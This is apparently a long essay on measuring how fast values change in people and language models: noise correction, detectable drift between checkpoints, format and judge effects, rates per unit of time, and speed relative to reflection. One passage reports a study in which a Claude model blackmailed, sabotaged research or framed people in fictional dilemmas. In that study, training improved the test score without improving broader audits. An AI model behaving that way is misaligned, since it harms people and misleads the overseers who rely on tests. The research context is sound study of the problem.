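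correlation after t years = reliability × (change × (persistence^t − 1) + 1)

*Change* is the share of the reliable variation that can change, and *persistence* is how much of that part carries over from one year to the next. When t is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the correlation equals the reliability. After many years, persistence^t approaches 0 and the correlation levels off at reliability × (1 − change).

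The table shows what the model predicts for three imaginary traits.

| Trait | Reliability | Change | Persistence | At once | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of it changes, quickly | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| All of it changes, slowly | 0.60 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
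| Nothing changes, but the test is poor | 0.40 | 0 | – | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

All three have a retest correlation of 0.40 after five years, so a researcher who retested only then couldn't tell them apart. The researcher would also need retests after short intervals to estimate reliability, and after long ones to see whether the correlation levels off.

Bagaïni and colleagues found broadly similar patterns of change in self-descriptions, reports of risky behaviour and the much noisier experimental tasks. Inconsistent choices between lotteries are therefore weak evidence that people's appetite for risk is unstable. Tests with several questions were considerably more reliable than single questions. When surveys are months or years apart, the model can't separate a mood that lasts a week from a mistake in answering.

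*The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences* (Salamanca, 2018) uses a third year of survey answers to remove the noise. The answers come from a Dutch household survey that asked people every year how far they agreed with six statements about financial risk and ten about patience. Noise lowers the one-year and two-year correlations between answers by the same proportion, so dividing the two-year correlation by the one-year correlation cancels it. If the one-year correlation is 0.70 and the two-year correlation is 0.68, for example, the underlying persistence from one year to the next is 0.68 ÷ 0.70, or 0.97. Salamanca's regressions use this principle.

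| | Risk aversion | Patience |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence from year to year, uncorrected | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Persistence from year to year, corrected | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| Share of variation due to measurement error | 30% | 36% |

The correction makes a large difference over several years. The uncorrected figure for risk aversion implies a correlation of only 0.17 after five years (0.699⁵), while the corrected figure of 0.97 implies 0.86. Even at the corrected rate, the correlation would fall to 0.54 after twenty years. In Salamanca's main results, risk aversion and patience both change slowly, although the statistical tests give conflicting results on whether patience changes at all, and the estimates vary considerably in smaller groups.

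This method removes only errors that differ from year to year. Someone who misunderstands a statement the same way every time will look stable.

### When people come to read a question differently

Random errors tend to cancel out across a large group, but a whole population can also start to understand a question differently, just as a patient's idea of a "4" can change after an illness. If several questions measure the same value, psychologists can test for such shifts. They model each answer as:

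answer = starting point + weight × value + error

The weight is how strongly the answer depends on the value, and the starting point is the answer someone would give if her level of the value were zero on the model's scale. A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if its weights and starting points are the same at both dates.

Suppose a survey measures how much people value security by asking about safe streets, a stable government and locked doors. After a police campaign against burglary, the average answer about locked doors rises by half a point and the other two don't change. If people had come to value security more, all three averages should have risen in proportion to their weights. The starting point of the locked-doors question has probably shifted instead, so people who value security as much as before now give a higher answer to it.

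Researchers usually test in steps whether the questions work the same way at both dates. They first check that the same questions group together, then require each question's weight to be equal at both dates, then its starting point as well. If the model fits much worse after a step, at least one question works differently at the two dates. Equal weights are enough for studying how a value relates to other things, but comparing averages also requires equal starting points. When only one question fails, researchers can let its weight or starting point differ between dates and rely on the others.

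The test can't detect a shift that affects all the questions alike. If people start to call everything about safety "very important" out of habit, all three answers rise, just as they would if people cared more. The test also doesn't work on a value measured by only one question, such as power in Leijen and colleagues' scoring of the Dutch list.

A similar check helps when comparing models with people. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested whether a model's answers to different questions are correlated in the same way as people's. A model could closely match people's average answers without matching these correlations. A score that combines several questions may therefore measure something different in a model than it does in people.

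### How far apart must two checkpoints be?

Suppose a checkpoint answers yes to about half of 50 yes-or-no questions. The standard error of that share is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50), or 0.07. If a second checkpoint answers 50 other questions, its share has about the same standard error, so the difference between the two shares has a standard error of √(0.07² + 0.07²), or 0.10. The difference must exceed 1.96 × 0.10, or about 0.20, before we can rule out sampling error at the usual 5% level, so a rise from 50% to 65% could still be sampling error.

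Putting the same questions to both checkpoints can lower this threshold, because neither then gets an easier set. The error now depends on how many answers switch between yes and no:

standard error of the difference ≈ √(number of switched answers) ÷ number of questions

If the two checkpoints' answers are unrelated, about 25 of the 50 switch, and the standard error is 0.10 as before. If only nine switch, the standard error is 0.06, and a difference of about 0.12 is enough to suggest a real change. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason.

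A test will miss a real difference that only just reaches the threshold about half the time. Kaplan therefore reports the smallest drift that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors, or 0.28 in the example with separate questions. Kaplan's test of self-interest, with 30 questions in six wordings each, could detect a drift as small as about 3 percentage points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time. For models that gave it 63% or 85% of the time, the smallest detectable drift was between 6.5 and 11 points, because answers vary more when the rate is closer to 50%.

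Repeating a question adds less evidence than asking a new one. Bhatia and colleagues' 250 answers per topic, for example, come from 50 questions asked five times each. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, cites work showing that the correct standard error can be over three times the one researchers get by treating every answer as independent.

Kaplan deals with this by resampling whole questions. A program draws 30 questions at random, with replacement, from the original 30, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the wordings of each question together, recalculates the drift, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the drift depends on which questions happened to be in the test.

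### Why an unchanged model seems to move

Models can answer inconsistently even at settings that leave little to chance. Zhang and colleagues ran each task five times on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 at such a setting. The models were highly consistent in mathematics, but when they guessed which emoji went with a message, their answers varied for over half of the messages.

Random measurement error makes distances look larger on average. Suppose we measure an unchanged model's ten values twice, and the random differences between the two scores for each value have a standard deviation of 0.1. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of scores will be about √10 × 0.1, or 0.32, because squaring the differences stops positive and negative ones from cancelling out. On average, the squared measured distance equals the squared real distance plus the squared distance due to error, so we can roughly correct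 for the error by subtracting its square. If two checkpoints measure 0.40 apart, the real distance is probably nearer to √(0.40² − 0.32²), or 0.24.

A *permutation test* gives a baseline for any measure of distance. Researchers pool the answers from both checkpoints, shuffle them and split them into two new groups. These groups no longer correspond to the checkpoints, so any distance between them is due to chance. After several thousand shuffles, researchers can see how often chance alone produces a distance as large as the real one. If both checkpoints answered the same questions, researchers should shuffle the answers within each question.

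Sampling the same model twice measures the noise more directly. Kaplan did this with 40 models and settings, and the two samples typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. The difference looked statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected with a 5% error rate. Without a second sample, researchers can estimate the noise by assuming that nothing changed. *The Moving Target* (2026) calculates how far the scores of two successive releases would differ if both had the same underlying rate. It warns that this estimate can be too high or too low, partly because the calculation treats related answers as independent.

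Training adds randomness that none of these baselines includes. *Signal and Noise* (2025) distinguishes the effects of changing the random seed, reordering the training documents, and stopping at one checkpoint instead of the next. A score that rises between steps 500 and 600 may fall back by step 700. Researchers should train on a dataset more than once before attributing a change to it. When Kaplan repeated some of the fine-tuning with a different seed, the results agreed within their margins of error.

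### Wording, order and format

More samples don't help if the format of a question pushes answers in one direction. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models of the time 180 survey questions. They varied whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to answer with an option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries. A researcher who changed the format between two checkpoints could therefore mistake its effect for a change in values as large as a difference between cultures.

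*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) also found that models struggled to give consistent answers when the options were reversed, but ending the question with a colon instead of a question mark made little difference. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the answers sometimes depended on whether "God" was capitalized or "organisation" was spelled with an s or a z. That study used between 6 and 20 versions of each question and combined the results.

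Decisions in described scenarios may vary less with wording than questionnaire answers do. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five wordings of each task and found that scores varied by 9.3% of their average on Schwartz's questionnaire, compared with 2.5% for decisions in scenarios. The percentages come from different scales, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), which retested models after three or four weeks, points out that a model can make the same choice every time it gets a particular prompt and still choose differently when the surrounding story changes. Repeating a prompt word for word won't reveal this sensitivity.

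Training can change how a format biases a model's answers, so the bias may not cancel out in a comparison between checkpoints. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of answer order varied more from question to question after OLMo 3 had gone through direct preference optimization. Anyone who used a single order before and after that stage could have mistaken this for a change of opinion. The same paper measured how far a user's opinion swayed the finished model on each question. On one scale, this measure had a reliability of 0.92 across two wordings of the opinion but −0.01 across two answer orders, so a check of the wording alone would have missed the problem.

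The obvious remedy is to use both orders at every checkpoint. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) does this with Schwartz's questionnaire.

Base models pose a harder problem, because they may need a text to complete, such as "Question: … Answer:", instead of a direct question. Comparing a base model with a chat model then mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the base model first. Researchers who don't want to do that could give the chat model both kinds of prompt to see how much the prompt alone matters.

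Leaving out a neutral option can also produce preferences. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. It chose "No preference" every time that option was available, but otherwise favoured some countries over others, as it had in Mazeika and colleagues' experiments. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers come largely from the format. That may go too far, because GPT-4o could have a slight but consistent leaning and also have learned to decline such comparisons. If a later checkpoint chose the neutral option more often, it would seem to have lost its preferences on tests that offer that option and kept them on tests that don't.

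### When the judge changes

When a second model classifies the answers, switching to a new version of that model can make values appear to change even if the answers haven't. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), several models reviewed the same scientific papers. With one set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Changing the instructions moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

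When Kaplan's judge classified 600 answers a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them, and it contributed only 2–16% of the noise in comparisons. But a judge that is consistent with itself can still apply a different standard from the judge that replaces it, so researchers should keep the original answers and have one judge score all the checkpoints. Even then, the judge may reverse some close decisions when rerun. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran unchanged versions of Claude Sonnet as judges, and on one benchmark the leading model changed 12% or 15% of the time, depending on the Sonnet version.

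A commercial model can also change while its version number stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's answers in June and August and found that one component of its bias had halved while another had not changed. At the low-effort setting, the model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and none in August. An overall score might not have shown any of this. The paper recommends recording the date of every test as well as the model version.

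### When the test improves and the audit doesn't

A change can be far too large to be measurement error and still appear only on the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study at Anthropic, which develops Claude. In their test, Claude Sonnet 4 faced fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time.

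Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the test to 15%. When the training examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Judged by the test alone, the model had improved a great deal. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

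In another dataset, users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them, so the examples looked much less like the test. Training on about a tenth as much of this data produced the same improvement on the test, and the model also did better in an audit. This suggests that the first method had mainly taught the model how to behave in one kind of story.

The results come from one company's audits of its own models in a limited set of situations. Still, they give researchers good reason to keep some test questions out of training and to make them quite unlike the training questions. A real change in values should also appear in the answers to those questions.

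## Turning the size of a change into a rate

Once a change is clearly larger than the measurement error, researchers can divide it by the time it took to get a rate. The rate depends on which dates they compare, which units they use and what they count as time. For example, one value can change faster than another when both are measured in points, but more slowly when each change is measured relative to how much people differ on that value.

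### Average speed, momentary speed and levelling off

Some of the best data on speed concern attitudes rather than values. In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, Charlesworth and Banaji (2022) analysed 7.1 million tests that Americans took on the Project Implicit website between 2007 and 2020. Visitors report their explicit attitude by rating their preference between two groups on a seven-point scale. A sorting task measures their implicit attitude. For example, visitors get a positive score if they sort faster when straight people share a key with good words, and gay people with bad words, than when the pairs are swapped. A score of zero means no preference. Different volunteers take the tests each month, so the results show changes in the average but not in individuals. Charlesworth and Banaji reweighted the scores to keep the mix of ages, races and political views constant.

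The average implicit preference for straight people fell from 0.33 at the start of 2007 to 0.16 at the start of 2017 and 0.12 at the end of 2020. The average rate is:

average rate = (later score − earlier score) ÷ time between them

The rate of change was −0.017 points a year over the first ten years and −0.010 points a year over the next four. *Acceleration* is the change in the rate divided by the time it took. The midpoints of the two periods are seven years apart, so the acceleration was about 0.001 points per year per year, which means the fall was slowing down. The *momentary rate* is the slope of the curve at a single date. Researchers can't observe it directly, but they can estimate it from closely spaced scores.

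A change that slows down may be approaching a plateau. A common formula for this is:

distance from the plateau after t years = starting distance × e^(−kt)

If the plateau is zero, k is 0.072 in both periods, so by this measure the change hadn't slowed down. The preference lost about 7% of what remained each year, and would halve every 9.6 years. The curve never quite reaches zero, whereas a straight line at the latest rate would reach it in 12 years. So anyone who reports a time to a plateau has to say how close to the plateau counts as reaching it, as Bhatia and colleagues do when they calculate drift time.

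Charlesworth and Banaji's central forecast was that the average would reach zero in late 2027. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) added 2.5 million tests from 2021 to 2024. The earlier forecast for the end of 2024 was 0.06, but the preference had risen slightly, from 0.11 to 0.12. The new central forecast is 2039. Four more years of data moved the predicted date by twelve years, which is a good reason not to extend a measured rate far beyond the years it came from.

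### Movement that leaves no net change

Someone who walks to the shops and back has covered some distance, though she ends up where she started. The same can happen to a value. Its *path length* adds up every movement, whatever the direction:

path length = Σ|each score − the score before it|

Among the German activists, openness to change fell by 0.18 and then recovered, so its path length was 0.36 and its net change was zero.

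Implicit preference for white over Black people fell from 0.33 in 2007 to 0.23 at the start of 2021, then rose to 0.25 by the end of 2024. The net change over these 18 years is 0.08, an average of 0.004 a year. The path length, which adds the fall and the rise, is 0.12, an average of 0.007 a year. Measuring too rarely makes change look slower than it was, because it misses reversals. Even 0.007 a year is too low, since the preference also rose for about a year around 2016, between the first two dates.

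Frequent measurement has the opposite problem, because it counts noise as movement. Suppose an attitude never changes, but each monthly average has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Neighbouring months will differ by about 0.011 on average, which adds up to a path of 0.14 a year. That is twenty times the speed just calculated for race. Charlesworth and colleagues therefore take their figures from a smoothed trend.

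### From points to standard deviations

In the growth model that Leijen and colleagues fitted to the Dutch panel, a Millennial woman of average age for her generation and without higher education loses 0.046 points a year on stimulation, or 0.55 over 12 years. That 12-year loss is about 0.7 standard deviations of people's starting levels, which have a variance of 0.609 and so a standard deviation of 0.78.

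The same calculation for other values produces a different ranking.

| Value, among Millennial women without higher education | Change per year | Change over 12 years | Standard deviation of starting levels | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | −0.046 | −0.55 | 0.78 | −0.71 |
| Power | −0.036 | −0.43 | 0.67 | −0.65 |
| Security | +0.030 | +0.36 | 0.46 | +0.78 |
| Universalism | +0.017 | +0.20 | 0.35 | +0.58 |

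Stimulation changed fastest when measured in points. But people differ less in how much they value security, so the smaller rise in security moved a typical Millennial further relative to other people.

The size of the change also depends on which standard deviation we use. The ones in the table leave out both temporary fluctuations and the differences explained by gender, education, generation and age in the model. If only 56% of the variation in observed scores were real, as in the earlier example, including the noise would raise the standard deviation for stimulation to about 1.04 and shrink the fall from 0.7 to about 0.5 standard deviations. The rates also depend on whom we choose. For a Millennial man with higher education, security rises by 0.041 a year instead of 0.030.

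The study's graph spaces the surveys equally, although they were one to three years apart, so readers may misjudge how fast values changed. A steady yearly change looks three times as steep between 2017 and 2020 as between 2008 and 2009.

Percentages can be even more misleading, because they depend on the starting value. Between 2007 and 2020, explicit preference for white over Black people and explicit preference for thin over fat people both fell by about 0.3 points. But the racial preference started at 0.32 and the weight preference at 0.96, so the first fell by 98% and the second by 31%, which makes racial attitudes seem to have changed three times as fast. The table compares the changes in points and percentages for all six attitudes that Charlesworth and Banaji tracked.

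| Preference | Explicit: fall in % | Explicit: fall in standard deviations | Implicit: fall in % | Implicit: fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over gay people | 75 | 0.41 | 65 | 0.44 |
| White over Black people | 98 | 0.30 | 26 | 0.20 |
| Light over dark skin | 79 | 0.23 | 25 | 0.19 |
| Young over old people | 22 | 0.09 | 8 | 0.10 |
| Non-disabled over disabled people | 37 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.02 |
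| Thin over fat people | 31 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.02 |

(The implicit figures for weight start in 2010, because the website changed the pictures that year.)

Measured in standard deviations, implicit attitudes to sexuality and age changed about as fast as explicit ones. For disability and weight, the preferences people reported became much weaker, but their implicit scores hardly moved. The change in implicit attitudes to sexuality was about twenty times as large as the change for disability, even though both were measured with the same kind of test on the same website. The test itself is therefore unlikely to explain why some attitudes changed so much faster than others.

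Percentage changes become more misleading as the starting score approaches zero. Explicit preference for light skin rose by 108% between 2021 and 2024, but only from 0.04 to 0.09 on a seven-point scale.

### Pop songs and finches

Biologists also scale rates by how much a population varies. Gingerich named one such unit the *haldane*, after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane:

rate in haldanes = difference between the averages ÷ (standard deviation × number of generations)

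Researchers calculate the averages and the standard deviation from the logarithms of the measurements, so a 10% change counts the same in a mouse and an elephant. If the average log beak depth of a finch population rises by 0.02 in one generation, and the standard deviation is 0.1, the rate is 0.2 haldanes. Centred value scores don't have usable logarithms, because many are negative, but researchers can divide a change in them by the standard deviation, as in the Dutch example.

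The Dutch figure describes change in the same people as they age, so it isn't an evolutionary rate, which compares a population with its successors. If every generation loses interest in excitement between 20 and 35, and each new one starts where the last one did, individuals will keep changing while the population stays the same.

Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues applied the biologists' methods to culture in *The pace of modern culture* (2020). According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they analysed 17,094 American hit songs from 1960 to 2010, 2,210 car models from 1950 to 2010, 2,203 novels from 1840 to 1890 and 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal* from 1960 to 2008. They tracked traits such as loud guitars, engine power and how much novels dealt with grief. They compared how fast these traits changed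 with rates of change in animals such as Darwin's finches, which biologists had studied because they hoped to see evolution happen.

Culture changed at about the same pace as the animals did. Many traits swung back and forth without moving far from where they started. Guitar rock, for example, goes out of fashion, sounds fresh again a few years later and returns to the charts. According to Inside Science, the researchers had no data on modern gadgets, which may well change faster.

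*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012), by contrast, had found that artefacts change faster than animals. It compared 573 rates of change in artefacts such as arrowheads, pots and pipes with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. Artefacts typically changed by 2.2% over one year and 42% over a thousand years, while animals changed by 1.4% and 6%. Lambert and colleagues chose fast-evolving animals, which would narrow the gap in their comparison.

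Lambert and colleagues also took a generation of pop songs to be about a year, while Perreault took a generation of culture to be 20 years, like a human one. With a 20-year generation, the same yearly change in songs would give a rate per generation 20 times as high. Songs don't have parents in any strict sense, so the data can't show which length is right.

### Why longer intervals give slower rates

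Perreault found that rates fall as the interval between measurements gets longer. *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*, a review, reports the same pattern for genes, bodies and the formation of new species. It also appears in people's values. If scores have the same spread at two dates and a correlation of r, the typical difference between a person's two scores, in standard deviations, is:

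typical difference = √(2 × (1 − r))

The table applies this to retest correlations that Smallenbroek and Stanciu collected from other studies and to the average correlation over 12 years in the Dutch panel.

| Time between surveys | Correlation | Typical difference | Apparent rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.75 | 0.71 | 6.1 |
| One to two years | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.6 |
| Twelve years | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.09 |

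People seem to change about seventy times as fast over six weeks as over twelve years. The six-week rate works out to six standard deviations a year, and nobody's values really move that fast. Most of the difference measured after six weeks is probably noise. Noise is about as large after six weeks as after twelve years, so dividing it by the shorter time gives a much higher rate. O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that noise explains the same pattern in biology. When they randomized the amounts of change in their datasets, rates still fell as intervals got longer.

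Perreault gives two other reasons why average rates tend to be lower over longer intervals, and both would apply even to perfect measurements. A longer interval is more likely to include reversals that cancel out. Many traits can also change only by a limited amount. A rating on a seven-point scale can't rise by more than six points, however long we wait, so its average rate of change must eventually fall.

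How much the rate falls over longer intervals can help distinguish these patterns. If a trait moves steadily in one direction, the rate is the same over any interval. If it wanders at random, an interval ten times as long produces about three times the change (√10), so the rate drops to about a third. If the amount of change doesn't depend on the interval, the rate drops to a tenth. In Perreault's cultural data, the rate drops to a quarter, which is closest to random wandering.

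For traits that follow a random walk, *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* recommends dividing the variance of the changes by time, because the result is the same over any interval. It also warns that ordinary rates are meaningless if the amount of change doesn't depend on the interval. Researchers who compare rates should therefore use intervals of similar length, or publish the change at several intervals to show the pattern.

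### Speed within a training run

In the WildChat run of Bhatia and colleagues, the neutral score on immigration rose by 0.38 and neared its peak after 9% of training. If the whole rise happened in that time, the rate was 0.042 per 1% of training. If the rise had been spread evenly over the whole run, the rate would have been 0.0038, about one-eleventh as fast. Measurements at only the start and end would show the same average rate in both cases.

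The true peak speed could be higher, because nobody tested the model before step 500. It could also be lower, because the score at step 500 was only within the margin of error of its peak, so part of the 0.38 may have come later.

A larger change in values isn't always a faster one. When Bhatia and colleagues applied preference optimization to the fine-tuned model, SimPO raised the model's support for climate action by 0.27 and took 42% of the training stage to bring it close to its peak. PPO raised it by 0.20 but took 21% of the stage. PPO was therefore about one and a half times as fast, though this estimate is rough because the checkpoints were widely spaced.

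A share of the run is also a poor unit for comparing runs of different lengths. If Bhatia and colleagues had trained the WildChat model for twice as many steps and its values had not changed any further, the drift time would have halved to 4.5%, even though the values had changed no faster.

### Choosing a clock

Researchers who study models have several other clocks to choose from. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes.

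| Clock | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Time as people and institutions experience it | More computers can finish the same training sooner |
| Generations | Replacement of one population by the next | For songs or models, the length is a matter of choice |
| Training steps | Adjustments to the model's parameters | Some steps use more examples or make larger adjustments than others |
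| Tokens | Text the model has processed | A second pass over the same text counts again |
| Releases | Versions that users meet | One release may follow months of training, another a small correction |
| Conversations | Contact between the model and its users | The parameters may not change at all between conversations |

Steps and tokens are the most useful units for studying how training changes a model. Bhatia and colleagues' WildChat run used about 128 examples per step. With 256, the model would see the same data in half as many steps, so the same change would look twice as fast per step but equally fast per token. Their models also went through each dataset three times, so a researcher interested in the effect of new text should count the first pass separately.

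Calendar time suits questions about the people who use a model, because they live by the calendar regardless of what happens in a data centre. Suppose a model's stimulation score falls by 0.55 between two releases three months apart, on the same scale that Leijen and colleagues used. The Millennials' interest in excitement fell by the same amount over twelve years, so the model's score fell 48 times as fast. The comparison is meaningful if the questionnaire measures the same thing in people and models, which researchers would have to check first.

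It can also make sense to compare the shape of a change, including whether most of it came early, whether it levelled off and whether it later reversed. In the German panels, most of the change came between people's mid-twenties and mid-thirties, and in the WildChat run, most of it came in the first tenth of training. These patterns look similar, but the periods have different kinds of boundaries, because the developer decides when a training run ends and the researchers decide when a panel ends.

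We can't tell whether a change of 0.38 in 500 steps is faster than one of 0.55 in twelve years, because the first is a change in the probability of a neutral answer and the second is a change in a rating, and no number of steps corresponds to a year of someone's life. Counting words doesn't solve the problem either, because a person who hears as many words as a model processes in an hour of training also sleeps, argues, has children and forgets most of what she heard.

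Dividing each change by its own standard deviation doesn't put people and models on one scale, because the human figure measures spread between individuals and the model figure measures spread across a single model's repeated answers. If a rating moves by 0.3 points, that is 0.3 standard deviations in a population with a spread of 1, but three in a model with a spread of 0.1. The model would look ten times as changeable only because it answers consistently. Dividing both changes by the human standard deviation avoids this.

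Model releases resemble human generations only loosely. A human generation takes decades to replace the one before, and the two overlap, while a developer can switch every user to a new model in a day. Suppose a developer replaces a model after a million conversations, during which its parameters stayed fixed. Dividing the change in values by a million gives a tiny rate per conversation, but no user would have experienced that rate, because the change happened all at once.

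## Does speed relative to the capacity for reflection matter more than size?

A change in values that takes ten years leaves people time to notice it and turn back. The same change in a month may be over before they have thought about it. Perhaps, then, it matters less how far values move than whether the people affected can keep up. *Reflective capacity* is the ability of a person, group or model to notice a change in its values, examine it, and accept or reverse it. The claim is that a change is more worrying the further its rate exceeds the rate at which those affected can do this. As a ratio:

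speed-to-reflection ratio = rate of change in values ÷ rate at which those affected can notice, examine and reverse it

Suppose a woman's values change by 0.3 points a year on a questionnaire, and she can review 0.1 points of change a year. The ratio of change to review is 3, and after five years her values have moved 1.5 points but she has reviewed only 0.5 of them. If she could review at least 0.3 points a year, the ratio would be 1 or less and she would keep up.

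The ratio of speed to capacity for reflection is only an illustration. Researchers can estimate, with some difficulty, how fast values change, but they have no agreed unit for the capacity for reflection. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose separate limits on how far and how fast an AI system may change its users' preferences, but leave open how strict each limit should be.

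### Changes that people can steer

The philosophical case for the claim starts from the premise that people's values really do change. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that they must, because people keep encountering new situations they have no view about. A child can't already hold all the values she will have as an adult. Someone who thinks honesty means not saying false things may later decide that it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

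Ammann's series of essays argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others aren't, depending on how the change came about rather than whether the new values are better. This avoids the problem that a person will tend to reject her new values if she judges them by her old ones, and approve of them if she judges them by the new ones. On this account, a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it herself and the more easily she can slow, stop or redirect it. Speed matters because she can't stop a change that finishes before she notices it.

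The idea has roots in John Stuart Mill's argument for liberty. People have often been wrong about what is good, so they should leave themselves and others room to change their minds. This gives us a reason to object both when someone changes our values without our involvement and when someone prevents us from changing them. A rule that kept all change as small or as slow as possible would be open to the second objection.

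The philosopher Agnes Callard adds a reason why good changes often take time. In her account of aspiration, which Ammann summarises, people sometimes pursue a value they don't yet hold. Someone may want to appreciate fine cooking while having only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" of what is good about it. She can't judge the value properly until she has partly acquired it, so she tries a little, learns more about what she was after, and decides whether to go on. A pill that made her love fine cooking overnight would give her the same taste, but no chance to stop along the way.

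That seems to me the best argument for the claim, but it supports judging speed relative to the capacity for reflection better than it supports a fixed speed limit. Callard's aspirant needs to go through the steps, but a quick learner might go through all of them in a month.

The same essay also contains a counterexample. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes *transformative experiences*, such as becoming a parent or nearly dying, which change people in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. These changes can be fast and hard to undo, but most people go through at least one such experience and don't generally try to avoid them.

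### When conditions change too fast

Some systems remain stable under every condition they meet, but not when conditions change too quickly. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes a simple climate model in which some rates of change are dangerous even though no level is. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2021) gives examples from other fields. Some nerve cells stay quiet while a voltage rises slowly to a very high level, but fire if it rises fast. Peatlands may suddenly release their carbon if the air above them warms faster than a critical rate.

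*Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert* (2022) has an example with one equation:

rate of change of x = (x + y)² − 1

Here x is the state of the system and y is the outside condition. For any fixed y, x has a resting point at −1 − y and an edge two units higher, at 1 − y. It settles at the resting point if it starts below the edge and grows without limit if it starts above. When y rises, the resting point and the edge both move down by the same amount, and x follows them. If y rises fast enough, the edge overtakes x. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) points out that a system of this kind is equally stable at every fixed setting, so no value of y is dangerous by itself.

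In the example, y rises from 0 to 3, slowly at first, fastest halfway, and slowly again at the end. We can work out how fast is too fast for a rise of any size, L. If y follows the curve

rate of change of y = r × y × (L − y)

then x ends up exactly on the edge when r = 4 ÷ (L × (L − 2)). The top speed of y, which it reaches halfway, is r × L² ÷ 4. So the system tips if the top speed is more than L ÷ (L − 2).

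| Total rise in y | Top speed above which the system tips |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | It never tips |
| 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.25 |

So size matters even in a theory about speed. A rise of less than 2 is harmless even if it happens instantly, because it can't carry the edge past x. Above 2, the larger the rise, the slower it must be for the system to tolerate it.

To apply this to values, we could let x be a person's actual values and the resting point be the values she would settle on if she had unlimited time to think about her present circumstances. A new job or a new technology moves the resting point, and reflection pulls her towards it. In this model, her trouble could come entirely from how fast the resting point moves. But nobody has measured how strongly reflection pulls or where the edge is, so we can't tell from the model whether people are like this.

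The comparison also has a more basic problem, because keeping up is always good in the equation. A cult recruit whose values immediately follow the leader's latest teaching keeps up perfectly with her circumstances, yet she hardly reflects. To exclude cases like hers, we have to define the resting point as the values she would endorse on reflection, which we can't observe.

The theory also gives us no reason to trust slow change. Wieczorek and colleagues contrast these systems with ones that have a critical level, such as a shallow lake that loses its underwater plants once the water holds too many nutrients, however slowly they build up. They also warn that a system can tip even when conditions change much more slowly than it recovers, because a small change in conditions can move the resting point a long way. So even if we could measure the speed-to-reflection ratio, we couldn't assume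 that trouble starts at 1.

### Changes that nobody decides on

The strongest evidence against a simple speed limit comes from changes that people don't notice. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes a holiday that one of his relatives took with two friends. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily FitBit goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

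C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for what happens when someone with rich or still developing values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets that version dominate her decisions without adapting it. His main example is law school. Before *US News & World Report* ranked American law schools, students often chose by visiting schools, comparing their missions and asking themselves what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that the rankings soon dominated most students' choices. Some students were only responding to employers, who also read the rankings, but a majority seemed to care about rank for its own sake.

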